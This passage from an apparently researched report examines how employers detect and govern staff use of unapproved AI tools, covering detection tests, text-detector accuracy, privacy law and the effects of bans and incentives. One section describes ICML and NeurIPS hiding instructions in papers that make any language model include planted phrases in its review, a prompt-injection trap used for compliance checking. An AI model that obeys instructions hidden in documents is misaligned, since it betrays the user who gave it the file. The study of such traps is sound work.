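Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Canale and Soulis tested it on the same cases they had used to fix earlier versions. One of those versions had flagged the script with the inherited setting, and another had missed all the agents at four of the AI providers. They acknowledge that the results therefore don't show how the program handles new cases. Agent Detector also found two of the twelve agents in only three of the five runs. When Canale and Soulis repeated the test five times with an administrator's rights, it found eleven agents and missed the twelfth every time.

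Most of Agent Detector's problems were with timing. Many AI services share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so an address alone does not identify them. The program therefore checks which domain names Windows has recently looked up, but Windows deletes these records within minutes. In one test, twelve agents each kept a connection open for six minutes, three at each of four providers with shared addresses. After 295 seconds, the program could not link any of the connections to an AI service. An hourly scan would usually miss such an agent. Connections to Anthropic were easier to recognise because it publishes addresses reserved for its models.

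The agent that Agent Detector missed in the administrator runs contacted its model every ten seconds and closed the connection in between. In a separate experiment, 40 scans at random moments detected it 15 times (38 per cent). With so few scans, the true rate could be anywhere from 23 to 54 per cent.

That rate is less discouraging for an agent that someone uses all day. If each hourly scan has an independent 38 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one detection in five working hours is:

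1 − 0.625⁵ ≈ 90 per cent

Someone who runs an agent for ten minutes a week would probably go undetected for a long time. Agent Detector also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, another that ran in a virtual machine, and a third that reached its model through an unlisted relay. Software that records activity continuously might catch agents that run only briefly, but it would collect far more data about staff.

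Commercial products were much easier to find. Agent Detector agreed with a separate inventory script in all nine checks of tools on the workstation, including three tools that someone had uninstalled but that had left folders behind. But it also found background services from two AI products, which run whether or not anyone uses the products, so a report that a tool is active does not prove that the laptop's owner has been using it.

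### How many flags are right

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false flags if few laptops have an unapproved agent. Suppose an employer has 2,000 laptops, and its detector flags 90 per cent of those with such an agent and 5 per cent of the others. The employer should expect most flags to be false if fewer than about 105 of the laptops have one.

| | 200 laptops have an agent | 40 laptops have an agent |
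|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 180 | 36 |
| False flags | 90 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 27% |

In general, if p is the share of laptops with an agent, d the detection rate and f the rate of false flags:

share of flags that are right = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

When agents are rare, reducing false flags raises the share of correct flags far more than finding the last few agents does. With 40 true cases, finding all of them would raise that share only from 27 to 29 per cent, while cutting the false-flag rate from 5 to 0.5 per cent would raise it from 27 to 79 per cent.

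The endpoint test cannot supply the rates for this calculation. Even if the nine harmless workloads were a random sample of ordinary software, a detector that wrongly flags 28 per cent of such software would have a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them. Canale and Soulis also chose the workloads partly to fool the behavioural rules, so the sample was not random.

A second check can remove many false flags, but only if its errors differ from those of the first. The two behavioural rules flagged the same four harmless workloads, so requiring both to agree would not have removed any of them. Asking the laptop's user is a more independent check, and a much fairer one if the employer does not treat the flag as an accusation.

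### AI-written text

If an employee uses AI on a private phone, only signs in the finished work can reveal it. Programs that detect AI-written text have improved greatly, but most of the good ones are commercial. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from the University of Chicago, reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78 per cent of human-written text.

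The best detectors now rarely misclassify text that is entirely human-written or entirely AI-written. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human-written and 200 AI-written texts, and neither made a mistake. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found that the best large language models match specialised detectors. One of these models cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

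Mixed writing is much harder to detect, and it is probably more common in offices. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on scientific abstracts. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but it missed 26.5 to 45.2 per cent of AI-rewritten ones, depending on the field. The miss rate also varied strongly with the version of the model used, so an employer would have to keep retesting its detector as models change.

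In tests reported in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged 64 to 80 per cent and 38 to 49 per cent, respectively, of human-written abstracts that AI had lightly edited. These flags would be correct if an employer banned all AI use, but they would be false accusations if staff were allowed to polish their writing with AI. Both detectors missed more than 96 per cent of deliberately disguised AI text.

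The rate of false flags also depends on the threshold for calling a text AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and less confident verdicts were also counted as AI use. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an organisation should first decide how many false accusations it will tolerate and then choose a detector that meets that limit. In their test, only Pangram met a limit of 0.5 per cent without losing accuracy.

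The length of the passages a detector judges can change the outcome for hundreds of people. In 2026 NeurIPS, a large AI conference, used Pangram, which judges a paper passage by passage, to enforce a rule that people must write most of the text in its position papers. With its usual passages of 250 to 350 words, Pangram flagged at least 90 per cent of the passages in 42.7 per cent of papers. With passages of about 100 words, it did so in only 12.7 per cent. NeurIPS (2026) used the shorter passages and considered other evidence, such as authors' statements about their use of AI. It rejected 178 papers outright and requested evidence, such as earlier drafts, that 123 more had followed the rule.

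The organisers had good reason to trust Pangram on purely human writing, since it flagged fewer than half the passages in each of 159 papers from a conference held before ChatGPT's release. Their evidence on permitted editing was weaker. Pangram flagged none of the ten passages they tested, but the academic integrity study found many flags after light edits. The conference's high thresholds reduce the risk of false accusations but may not remove it.

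Text detectors may show that AI wrote a report, but not whether the worker used the company's approved assistant or a personal chatbot. They are therefore most useful where the employer forbids any use of AI for a task.

### Hidden instructions at ICML

The machine-learning conference ICML found a way to catch some forbidden AI use with almost no risk of a false accusation. In 2026 it assigned each researcher reviewing submitted papers to a rule that allowed either limited use of AI or none. Everyone under the no-AI rule had either chosen it or said they would accept it.

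Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* how they checked compliance as the conference's organisers. For each paper, they picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the file for any language model to include both in its review. A human reader would not normally see the instruction, but a chatbot given the file might follow it. The chance of picking any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use the right pair by accident.

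The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked each case, since a reviewer might have noticed the hidden text and quoted it. The organisers deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of submissions. Authors had nominated 398 of the reviewers in exchange for having these papers considered. The conference first linked the rejected papers to all 506 reviewers but later corrected this.

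The organisers put the chance of even one false flag among all the reviews under the strict rule at 0.0001. This figure is credible because it depends on their own random choice of phrases rather than on assumptions about how people write. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had developed the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* and found no false flags in more than 10,000 reviews. Some reviewers have since admitted breaking the rule, and the organisers thanked them.

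The number of violations the check missed is much less certain. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instructions over 80 per cent of the time. But the check works only if a reviewer gives the file to a chatbot and keeps the telltale phrases in the answer. The check was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The 795 reviews it caught were about 1 per cent of all reviews, a total that includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI. The share among reviewers who had agreed not to use AI must therefore have been higher, even without counting those who escaped detection.

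NeurIPS also hid instructions in papers later that year to catch reviewers using AI. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist, noticed a hidden instruction and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors were trying to manipulate the review. He also argued that the trap treated reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reported "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of reviews copied from chatbots.

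Another reviewer found the same instruction in all four of her papers, and a person might easily write the phrases that The Transmitter quotes, such as "The claims of the paper". If NeurIPS relied on such phrases without choosing them at random for each paper, its protection against false positives was much weaker than ICML's.

Employers could hide instructions in their own confidential documents, but the method suits few workplaces. An approved assistant would also read the instructions, which could spoil legitimate work and would not show which tool the worker had used. ICML could avoid this problem because one group of people had agreed not to use any AI.

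### Legal limits on monitoring staff

Software that searches laptops for AI also monitors employees. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for this monitoring. According to Canale and Soulis, the usual basis is the employer's legitimate interest in security, though public authorities need a different one for their official tasks. Consent is a poor choice because employees can rarely refuse freely. Clicking "accept" on a notice shows at most that the employee received the information.

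The GDPR also limits data collection to what the purpose requires and obliges employers to inform staff. If the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, the employer must first assess whether it is necessary and proportionate. Canale and Soulis advise employers to assume that an hourly scan of every laptop needs such an assessment. Even a scan that records only tool names gradually builds a timeline of when each person uses AI, so the employer also has to decide who may see the results and when to delete them.

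French labour law also requires employers to tell employees before using a device to collect personal information about them. A company with at least 50 employees must inform and consult its works council, which represents the staff, before it introduces a way to monitor their activity. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would do. Rules in other countries differ, so an international company may not be able to use the same system everywhere.

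These rules favour methods that collect little data. A list of outside tools with access to company mail usually reveals less about a person than a record of everything typed into a browser. Checking finished work is also less intrusive than monitoring an employee's laptop, because the employer receives the work anyway.

### Silent detection, notice or blocking

Under silent detection, the employer collects results without alerting a worker each time it finds a tool. Microsoft says that discovering AI applications has little effect on users, who notice nothing unless the employer blocks something. The employer can therefore measure false flags before they inconvenience anyone. It must still tell staff that monitoring takes place, at least where French law applies. Silent detection also doesn't help workers who don't know the rules, and surveys suggest there are many.

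Agent Detector instead opens a window that lists the tools it has found, links to the employer's AI policy and asks the worker to confirm. The window reappears at every hourly scan while an unapproved tool remains. Workers can then correct an innocent mistake or explain why the flag is wrong. But with the false-flag rate in the example above, 98 people with no unapproved agent could see the same window every hour, and they would soon stop reading it. A confirmation doesn't prove that the worker read even the first window, because another program running under the worker's account could create the same record.

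Blocking can stop data from leaving, unlike a notice after the event. But it needs the most accurate detection, since a false positive may stop someone's work. Canale and Soulis chose not to block because they expect blocking to push workers towards personal devices. Blocking is easier to justify for a narrow purpose, such as protecting an exam or a database of medical records, than for every AI tool on every laptop.

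For most employers, a sensible order would be to inform and consult staff, run a silent trial on a few laptops, and then introduce notices for the flags that prove reliable. Canale and Soulis recommend such a trial but have not yet run one, so nobody knows how many false flags their program would produce in a real company.

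## Bans, approved tools and rewards: what changes behaviour

Detecting an unapproved tool does not remove the worker's reasons for using or hiding it. Many people hide AI use because they expect colleagues to think less of them, and experiments suggest they are right. Employers have tried bans, approved tools, encouragement and bonuses, but most of the evidence on these measures concerns AI use that nobody had forbidden.

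### What colleagues think of AI users

People who use AI at work expect others to judge them harshly, and four experiments with 4,439 people found that others do (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025, *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*). In one experiment, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace (Dolan, 2025, *People who use AI may pay a social price*). They also said they would be less likely to disclose which tool they had used.

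Another 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated the employees with AI help as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the others. They did so regardless of the employee's age, gender or occupation.

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, measured a similar penalty among 1,026 engineers who reviewed the same piece of code. Reviewers who believed that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9 per cent lower on average. Here the penalty was larger for women and older workers. This may not conflict with Reif's results on age and gender, because the engineers judged work in their own field, while Reif's participants judged strangers from a brief description. Neither experiment shows what happens to someone whose colleagues already know their work well.

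The penalty also depends on the evaluator and the task. Reif and colleagues asked 1,718 people to act as hiring managers and choose between a candidate who used AI daily and one who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to pick the candidate who never used it, while managers who used it often preferred the daily user. In the last experiment, with 1,006 people, the penalty disappeared when the job was a digital task that suited AI, such as writing personalised emails. The stigma may have weakened since these experiments, because far more people now use AI themselves.

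People who fear this penalty seem more likely to hide their AI use in real jobs. *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting* found that anxiety about disclosure and fear of seeming less competent were the two strongest predictors of hiding AI use among the factors it examined. This is a correlation, and hiding AI use can itself make people anxious about disclosing it.

### When an evaluator can see the AI use

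In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) tested what workers do when their pay depends on someone who can see how much they rely on AI. He hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour marketplace, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories for $10. For each image, a worker chose a category, saw an AI recommendation and, if the two differed, could switch to the AI's answer. Workers knew the AI was right 85 per cent of the time, and none of them matched that accuracy on their own.

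A human resources specialist then scored each worker, and 30 per cent of the workers would get a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw every worker's accuracy and, for a randomly chosen two-thirds, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate each worker would be if they repeated the task with AI.

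| | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Correct in the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose AI use was visible relied on it about 14 per cent less and made more mistakes. They did not get better at rejecting the AI's errors, and they lost about as much accuracy as if they had ignored some of its recommendations at random. They gave up accuracy, the only thing the specialist was supposed to reward, to avoid looking dependent on AI.

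Half of the workers with visible AI use also learned that the specialist had been assured of their good record on the platform. This made no measurable difference. Some workers said the assurance had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using AI less.

Almog also asked 93 returning workers, whose own pay depended partly on how accurate their eventual partner was, to score other workers' results. The scorers gave about one point more for each extra percentage point of accuracy, but took off 0.36 points for each extra percentage point of AI reliance. Three more uses of the AI therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

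Almog's model shows how such a penalty changes a worker's decision. If p is the worker's confidence in their own answer, κ the AI's accuracy and λ the penalty for relying on it, the worker switches when:

p < κ − λ

Without a penalty, a worker should switch whenever their confidence is below 85 per cent. If they expected the penalty that the returning workers imposed, they would switch only below 49 per cent (0.85 − 0.36). Between those levels, they would keep an answer that was probably worse.

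The freelancers were using an approved tool and could not hide it, so the experiment does not measure concealment. An office worker in the same position could use a private phone instead. An employer that uses its AI logs to judge performance as well as to find security problems gives staff a reason to avoid the logged tool. Employers would be sensible to keep these logs out of performance reviews and tell staff so, although Almog did not test such a promise.

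The way an employer evaluates work may also affect whether people turn to outside tools. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports an online experiment in which some workers were told that AI would judge their output and others that people would. Those with an AI judge were more likely to use outside tools, including language models. They also produced more work, but of lower quality for a given quantity. AI developers that use models to check their paid raters' work might therefore encourage those raters to use a chatbot.

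### The compliance budget

People also break rules because following them takes effort. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. Their decisions depended largely on the drawbacks and benefits of compliance for themselves, and on what they thought these were for the company. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people will put only a limited amount of effort into compliance. They called this limit the compliance budget, and advised organisations to use it where compliance matters most.

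For example, an employee might tolerate 30 minutes of security chores a week. If passwords, file encryption and training already take 25 minutes, a slow approval process for AI tools that adds ten more will exceed that limit. The employee will then break some rule, probably one they can break unnoticed. Simplifying the password rules could therefore reduce unsanctioned AI use.

Workers can lose a lot of time if their employer bans AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that 19 per cent of surveyed Danish workers in the workplaces most supportive of chatbots reported saving more than an hour a day. People may exaggerate such savings, but an employee who believes they are real has a strong incentive to ignore a ban.

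Seventeen interviews are enough to suggest this theory but not to measure anyone's budget, and they took place long before chatbots became common. A larger study, *Comply or die is dead*, analysed 126 employees' reasons for not complying with security policies and again found that they felt security conflicted with productive work. This supports the general idea but does not show how much easier an approved AI tool must be before staff switch to it.

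### Asking people not to use AI

The best experiment on preventing forbidden AI use dates from July 2023. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, paid 720 people on Prolific, a platform that recruits participants for research, to summarise medical abstracts. They randomly divided them into nine groups. Some workers received no instruction about AI, some received an indirect request to use their own words, and some received a direct request not to use language models. The researchers also made AI harder to use for some workers, by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. A classifier then estimated how many summaries in each group came from a language model:

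| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The direct request alone reduced estimated use by less than four percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of about 80 people. Combining the direct request with either obstacle cut use by about 43 per cent. Across all the groups, the direct request and both obstacles had statistically significant effects, but the indirect request did not. Asking staff to "use good judgement" would therefore probably do little to reduce use.

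Forbidding AI may reduce honesty more than it reduces use. Among workers who faced no obstacle to using ChatGPT, 15.8 per cent admitted using it when they had not been asked to avoid it, compared with 3.0 per cent of those directly asked not to use it. Estimated use fell only from 27.6 to 24.0 per cent. A survey taken after such a ban would make it look very effective. However, the groups were small, and where copying was disabled, more workers admitted using ChatGPT after a direct request than without one. The evidence that people lied is firmer. The researchers identified 31 workers as AI users from near-certain signs, such as an impossibly fast answer or text left over from ChatGPT's website, and only 11 of them admitted it.

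Prevention also had drawbacks. Workers who were asked directly not to use AI included fewer of the essential keywords in their summaries, even when they seem to have written them without it. Disabling copy and paste removed one of the researchers' best clues to who was using a chatbot. Such obstacles are also much less effective now than in 2023, because chatbots can read images and many programs have AI built in.

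These workers had a single short job and faced no punishment for ignoring the request. A workplace ban could work better because employees have more to lose, but they also have more to gain from finishing their work quickly. Even severe penalties do not guarantee obedience. Hundreds of ICML's reviewers used AI after agreeing not to, and nearly all of them had papers rejected as a result. In the Melbourne survey, rule-breaking was most common in workplaces with a ban, although this does not show that the bans caused it.

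### A model in which bans barely help

In *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, Bello and Hastings (2026) conclude from a model that prohibition leaves the risk from personal AI accounts close to the baseline. The model has five levels of governance, from prohibition at the bottom to a fully monitored system at the top. Each higher level adds some of seven kinds of technical control, such as data loss prevention, web gateways and limits on access to data.

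One of the model's main outputs is a gap. This is the share of the protection in existing AI risk frameworks that an employer cannot enforce when workers use personal accounts:

gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × share of the seven controls in use)

The gap of 0.77 depends on the assumption that only a quarter of a framework's coverage is enforceable when the worker owns the account. Bans do poorly because Bello and Hastings define prohibition as a written policy with no technical controls, which makes the share of controls zero and leaves the gap at 0.77. With all seven controls, the gap falls to 0.08.

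An employer could also enforce a ban with technical controls. If it used three of the seven, the formula would give a gap of about 0.47, the same as for an employer that combined those three controls with an approved chatbot and training. The model cannot be used to compare how well the two policies work, because its numbers reflect only the technical controls.

Bello and Hastings acknowledge most of this. They describe the model as "directional and deterministic rather than empirical" and discuss the effects of policy and training only in words. They also varied the assumed quarter between 15 and 40 per cent and found that more controls always reduced the gap, but the formula guarantees that result. Their model supports the modest claim that a written ban gives no technical protection on its own, but it does not show how many employees would obey one.

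### Approved tools

An approved tool lets people follow the rules without losing the benefits of AI. It has to be good enough that people will want to use it, as Amazon found when its engineers objected to the company's preferred coding tool. The best before-and-after figures come from Netskope. Among AI users at its customer organisations, the share with personal accounts fell from 78 to 47 per cent in a year as managed accounts became more common.

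That fall could have happened without anyone giving up a personal account. The average organisation's number of AI users tripled over the same year, and most of the new users may have started on managed accounts. The approved tool might have kept many of them from opening personal accounts, which would still be useful, but the figures cannot show that either. Employers were also blocking AI sites, and some staff may have switched to using AI on their phones.

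An employer could test an approved tool by giving licences to randomly chosen teams first and comparing them with teams still waiting. The effect of the tool is then:

effect = change in teams with licences − change in teams still waiting

If personal account use fell from 60 to 35 per cent in teams with the tool and from 60 to 50 per cent in the others, the tool would account for 15 points of the 25-point fall. The employer would also need an anonymous survey about private phones, because employees who switched to their phones would appear in its network records to have stopped using personal accounts. Such a trial would cost little for a company that already plans to introduce the licences in stages.

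### Encouragement in Danish workplaces

The best evidence on employer encouragement comes from surveys that Humlum and Vestergaard ran with Denmark's statistics agency in late 2024. The surveys covered about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful. About 43 per cent of employers encouraged chatbot use, another 21 per cent allowed it and 6 per cent prohibited it.

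The table shows estimates for a typical worker, after adjustment for occupation, age, gender and experience.

| What the employer did | Had ever used a chatbot at work | Used one daily |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | 41% | 7% |
| Company chatbot only | 57% | – |
| Training only | 69% | – |
| Encouragement only | 76% | 18% |
| All three | 93% | 28% |

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reported use of 47 per cent among workers without encouragement and 83 per cent among those with it. These figures differ from those in the later version because each group included some workers with a company chatbot or training.

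Chatbot use was higher among staff whose employers only encouraged it than among those whose employers only provided a company chatbot. One plausible reason is that encouraged staff know their managers will not think less of them for using AI, while staff who are only given a software licence may not. Humlum and Vestergaard did not test this explanation, and they call the comparison descriptive. Employers may have encouraged chatbots because their staff already liked them.

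However, some of the usual alternative explanations look weak. Firm characteristics such as age, size and productivity explained only 1.3 per cent of the variation in encouragement within occupations. The results also held when the researchers controlled for workers' tasks or used coworkers' reports of the employer's policy.

These surveys do not show whether encouragement reduces unsanctioned use. The 41 per cent includes people whose employers allowed chatbots or had no policy, and the other rows do not separate company accounts from personal ones. Encouragement might increase the number of people on unapproved accounts. If it raises the number of AI users from 41 to 76 in every 100 workers, the share of users on unapproved accounts must fall by almost half to keep their number constant. Employers that encourage AI use should therefore provide managed accounts at the same time.

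### Bonuses and amnesties

In April 2025, the British law firm Shoosmiths offered its staff a shared £1 million bonus if they sent a million prompts to Microsoft Copilot within the firm's financial year (Shoosmiths, 2025). Four prompts per person per working day would have more than met the target, according to Legal Futures' *Major firm offers staff £1m bonus for million AI prompts*, and the firm planned to share usage figures every month. Law Gazette reports that staff reached the target four months early, although payment still depended on the firm's financial results.

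The scheme met its target, but that reveals little about unsanctioned AI use. The published results do not show how much staff used Copilot before the offer, how much they would have used it anyway, or whether they stopped using other chatbots. A firm that logs 600 of its staff's 1,000 weekly chatbot conversations has oversight coverage of 60 per cent. If a bonus adds 600 logged conversations a week, coverage rises to 75 per cent even if the 400 unlogged ones continue.

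Rewarding people for the number of prompts can also encourage pointless ones. The shared bonus limited this problem, because one person's extra prompts hardly affected whether the firm reached a million. For the same reason, the money gave each person little incentive to change tools, so the monthly updates and the leaders' visible support may have mattered more. Shoosmiths has since set aside a second £1 million. City AM's *City law firm Shoosmiths invests extra £1m in firm’s bonus pot* reports that the new bonus accompanies an internal AI accreditation programme and puts more weight on the quality of use.

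An amnesty lets staff report their use of unapproved tools without punishment, usually before a deadline. Staff may still keep quiet to avoid looking incompetent unless they can report in confidence. The Victorian child protection department took a milder approach, sending an email that asked for examples of safe ChatGPT use, and received only ten replies. The email did not invite staff to admit unapproved use, so an amnesty might do better.

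An employer could judge an amnesty by comparing staff reports with its web records. If the records show 60 AI tools and staff report only 12 of them, most users evidently did not trust the offer or did not notice it. If the employer then bans every reported tool, staff will probably not report the next one. Repeated amnesties may lead staff to ignore the rules and wait for the next deadline.

### Which remedies researchers tested on forbidden use

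| Remedy | Evidence | Behaviour measured | Had anyone forbidden it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request, with or without an obstacle | Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment | Crowd workers' use of language models | Yes |
| Obstacle without a request | The same experiment | The same | No |
| Written ban without controls | Bello and Hastings' model | None | – |
| Approved tool | Netskope's records | Use of personal accounts | In some organisations |
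| Encouragement | Humlum and Vestergaard's surveys | Any chatbot use at work | Rarely |
| Bonus | Shoosmiths' results | Prompts to an approved tool | No |
| Request for examples | The Victorian department's email | Replies from staff | No specific rule at first |

Only the crowd-work experiment randomly assigned people to a remedy and then measured AI use that they knew was forbidden. Its participants were not employees, and its chatbots are three years old. The evidence for approved tools and encouragement is more recent or covers many more people, but it is mostly about how to increase AI use. An employer that relies on it to reduce unsanctioned use has to assume that approved use will replace unsanctioned use.

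### When strict bans make sense

Strict bans are easiest to justify where one mistake could do lasting harm, for example when staff handle the names of police informants or a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A ban reduces the work people get done by roughly the same amount whether the documents are secret or routine, but it prevents much more harm when they are secret.

The usual objection is that bans push AI use out of sight. Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on how much use remains and how much more harmful it becomes:

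harm after the ban ÷ harm before = share of use that remains × relative harm of that use

In the crowd-work experiment, directly asking workers not to use AI and adding an obstacle left about 57 per cent of the AI use in place. A ban with the same effect would reduce total harm unless the remaining use became more than about 1.7 times as harmful. The request alone left 87 per cent, so its benefit would disappear if the remaining use became just 15 per cent more harmful. That could easily happen if staff moved from a logged company account to a private phone, because nobody could then trace the data or check what the AI contributed. If staff were already using personal accounts, a ban would not cause this loss of oversight, because the employer never had the transcripts.

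There is little direct evidence of how many people switch to a private device after a ban. Managers at infrastructure operators warned about it, and Bello and Hastings assert that bans lead people to hide AI use that was previously visible, but none of the experiments above measured it. This objection to bans is plausible enough that an employer should check whether staff are switching, but not strong enough to rule out every ban.

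The argument that workers will get around a ban is much weaker for dangerous models that are not public. A worker who cannot open ChatGPT on an office laptop can open it on a phone, but an unreleased model runs only on the developer's servers, so an employee of the developer who loses access has to use a less capable public model. Withdrawing access works only if the developer knows who has it, and Anthropic did not know who had access when contractors misused one of its models for several weeks.

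Secret data are harder to protect than a model because people can copy them. Bello and Hastings describe an employee of an American community bank who in 2026 used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank then blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to data. A block on the bank's network would not have stopped an upload from a personal device, but tighter access might have kept the records off that device.

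An employer can keep its most sensitive data on computers with no internet connection and require staff to leave their phones outside the room. Those staff still have work to finish, so the employer should also give them an approved model that runs on the closed network.

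## Lessons from shadow IT, personal devices and private messaging

Long before chatbots, staff brought personal computers, cloud software, smartphones and messaging apps to work without approval. Employers responded with many of the measures they now use on AI. This history is fairly good evidence of how unapproved tools are discovered and what happens to them afterwards. It is weaker evidence of which measures reduce their use, because hardly anyone tracked use before and after introducing a measure.

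### From office computers to cloud software

In late 1981, employees of Bank of America began buying personal computers for work. The bank's data-processing budget did not cover them, so individual offices claimed them as office supplies. In the summer of 1982 the purchasing department noticed unusually large orders from the ComputerLand chain. The bank then set aside money for small computers and chose the IBM PC as its standard. By early 1983 all its executives reportedly had one.

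The bank found the machines through its accounting records, without inspecting desks. Expense claims could reveal paid AI subscriptions in the same way, but not free accounts or subscriptions that workers pay for themselves.

Once staff had computers, they built their own tools on them. In a 2012 French survey of 129 IT managers, spreadsheet macros were the most common example of shadow IT (19 per cent), followed by other software (17 per cent) and cloud services (16 per cent). Cloud services made shadow IT easier still, because a department could subscribe to one without installing anything or asking for a server.

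Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, reviewed 107 academic publications on the subject from 2000 to 2018. They distinguish shadow IT, which a department hides from the IT department, from business-managed IT, which a department runs openly and with the IT department's agreement. Because the distinction depends on openness and agreement, the same spreadsheet can move from one category to the other without being changed.

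Canale and Soulis quote the review by Klotz and colleagues as concluding that heads of IT vastly underestimate the extent of shadow IT. The claim appears in the review's introduction, which cites a news article for it. It may well be true, but Klotz and colleagues did not test it.

Their own results concern what researchers have written about:

| Theme | Share of the 107 publications |
|---|---|
| Cause: shortcomings of the official systems | 41% |
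| Cause: poor understanding between IT and other departments | 41% |
| Cause: a slow IT department | 21% |
| Benefit: higher productivity | 33% |
| Risk: security and data privacy | 33% |
| Remedy: policies | 27% |
| Remedy: monitoring and identification | 22% |
| Remedy: awareness training | 11% |
| Remedy: fixing the official systems | 5% |

Oddly, researchers blamed inadequate official systems about eight times as often as they discussed improving them, though these percentages do not measure how common each cause is in practice. Only 16 of the publications were quantitative studies, and five of those were experiments. Most of the other publications were case studies and interviews, which are good at explaining why people build a tool but poor at measuring whether a policy stops them.

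One study in the review found that 80 per cent of employees who broke IT standards did not know they were doing so, which suggests that training would help. But another found that greater awareness of the risks might not reduce use, which counts against that popular remedy. Managers also disagree about the danger. In a study of cloud services, all ten IT managers interviewed raised security threats, but only four of the ten business managers did.

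Haag and colleagues, quoted by Klotz and colleagues, found that people who used shadow systems considered the official system just as useful as people who did not use them. Haag's team concluded that improving the official system would probably not stop individuals from using others. Improvements can still help, because a worker may have no official tool for a task, as many AI users report. But an employer should not expect a good approved chatbot to end the use of every other one.

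### What happened to 27 shadow systems

The review contains little about what organisations do with a shadow system once they find it. A later study, which Canale and Soulis cite, examined this for 27 such systems. Its researchers interviewed 29 people, some more than once, in 2015 and 2016. All the organisations were headquartered in Germany or Switzerland.

| Outcome | Systems |
|---|---|
| Replaced with another system | 11 |
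| Kept, and run openly by the department that built it | 8 |
| Kept, and taken over by the IT department | 4 |
| Phased out without a replacement | 4 |

The organisations therefore kept 12 of the 27 systems. Whether they kept a system depended largely on its quality. The systems they dropped usually had both technical faults and problems with people, such as reliance on a single developer or an outside consultant.

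A recycling company had bought a system that planned truck routes from GPS data. A consultant had set the price too low, the software firm went bankrupt and the technology was soon outdated. The company phased the system out and did not replace it because a large new business system was already on the way. A mid-sized bank had a system that automatically delivered market data to several departments. It worked well and many people relied on it, so the bank kept it and gave it to the IT department to run.

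Systems with many users were also less likely to disappear. Two of the eight did, compared with 13 of the other 19. They may have been better systems, but widely used systems are also harder to remove because other work comes to depend on them. An organisation has more choices if it finds an unapproved AI tool when three people are using it than when every department uses it for its monthly report.

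Relations between departments also affected what happened to shadow systems. An employee at an IT services company had built a planning database that gave unreliable data and was hard for anyone else to maintain. The company retained the employee's knowledge by involving them in building the replacement. A bank's marketing department refused to hand over its customer database and kept developing it with a consultant. The bank's IT department knew about the database but did not control it.

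The sample cannot show how common each outcome is in general, because the interviewers asked for cases that people considered critical or revealing. It also includes only systems that had been found, so it misses any that stayed hidden or that someone deleted before an audit.

### Personal phones and laptops

Bring your own device (BYOD) became a common term in 2009, when Intel noticed that more of its employees were connecting their own phones and laptops to the company network. Many employers at first banned this because of the security risks, but the bans were hard to enforce, and most employers later allowed it with conditions.

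Those conditions rely on mobile device management, software that lets an employer control some settings on a phone it does not own. It generally works as follows:

1. The worker installs a management app, which enrols the phone with the employer's server.
2. The server checks that the phone has a screen lock, encryption and recent security updates.
3. The company's mail and file systems admit the phone only while it passes these checks.
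4. If the worker loses the phone or leaves the company, the employer sends a command to erase its data.

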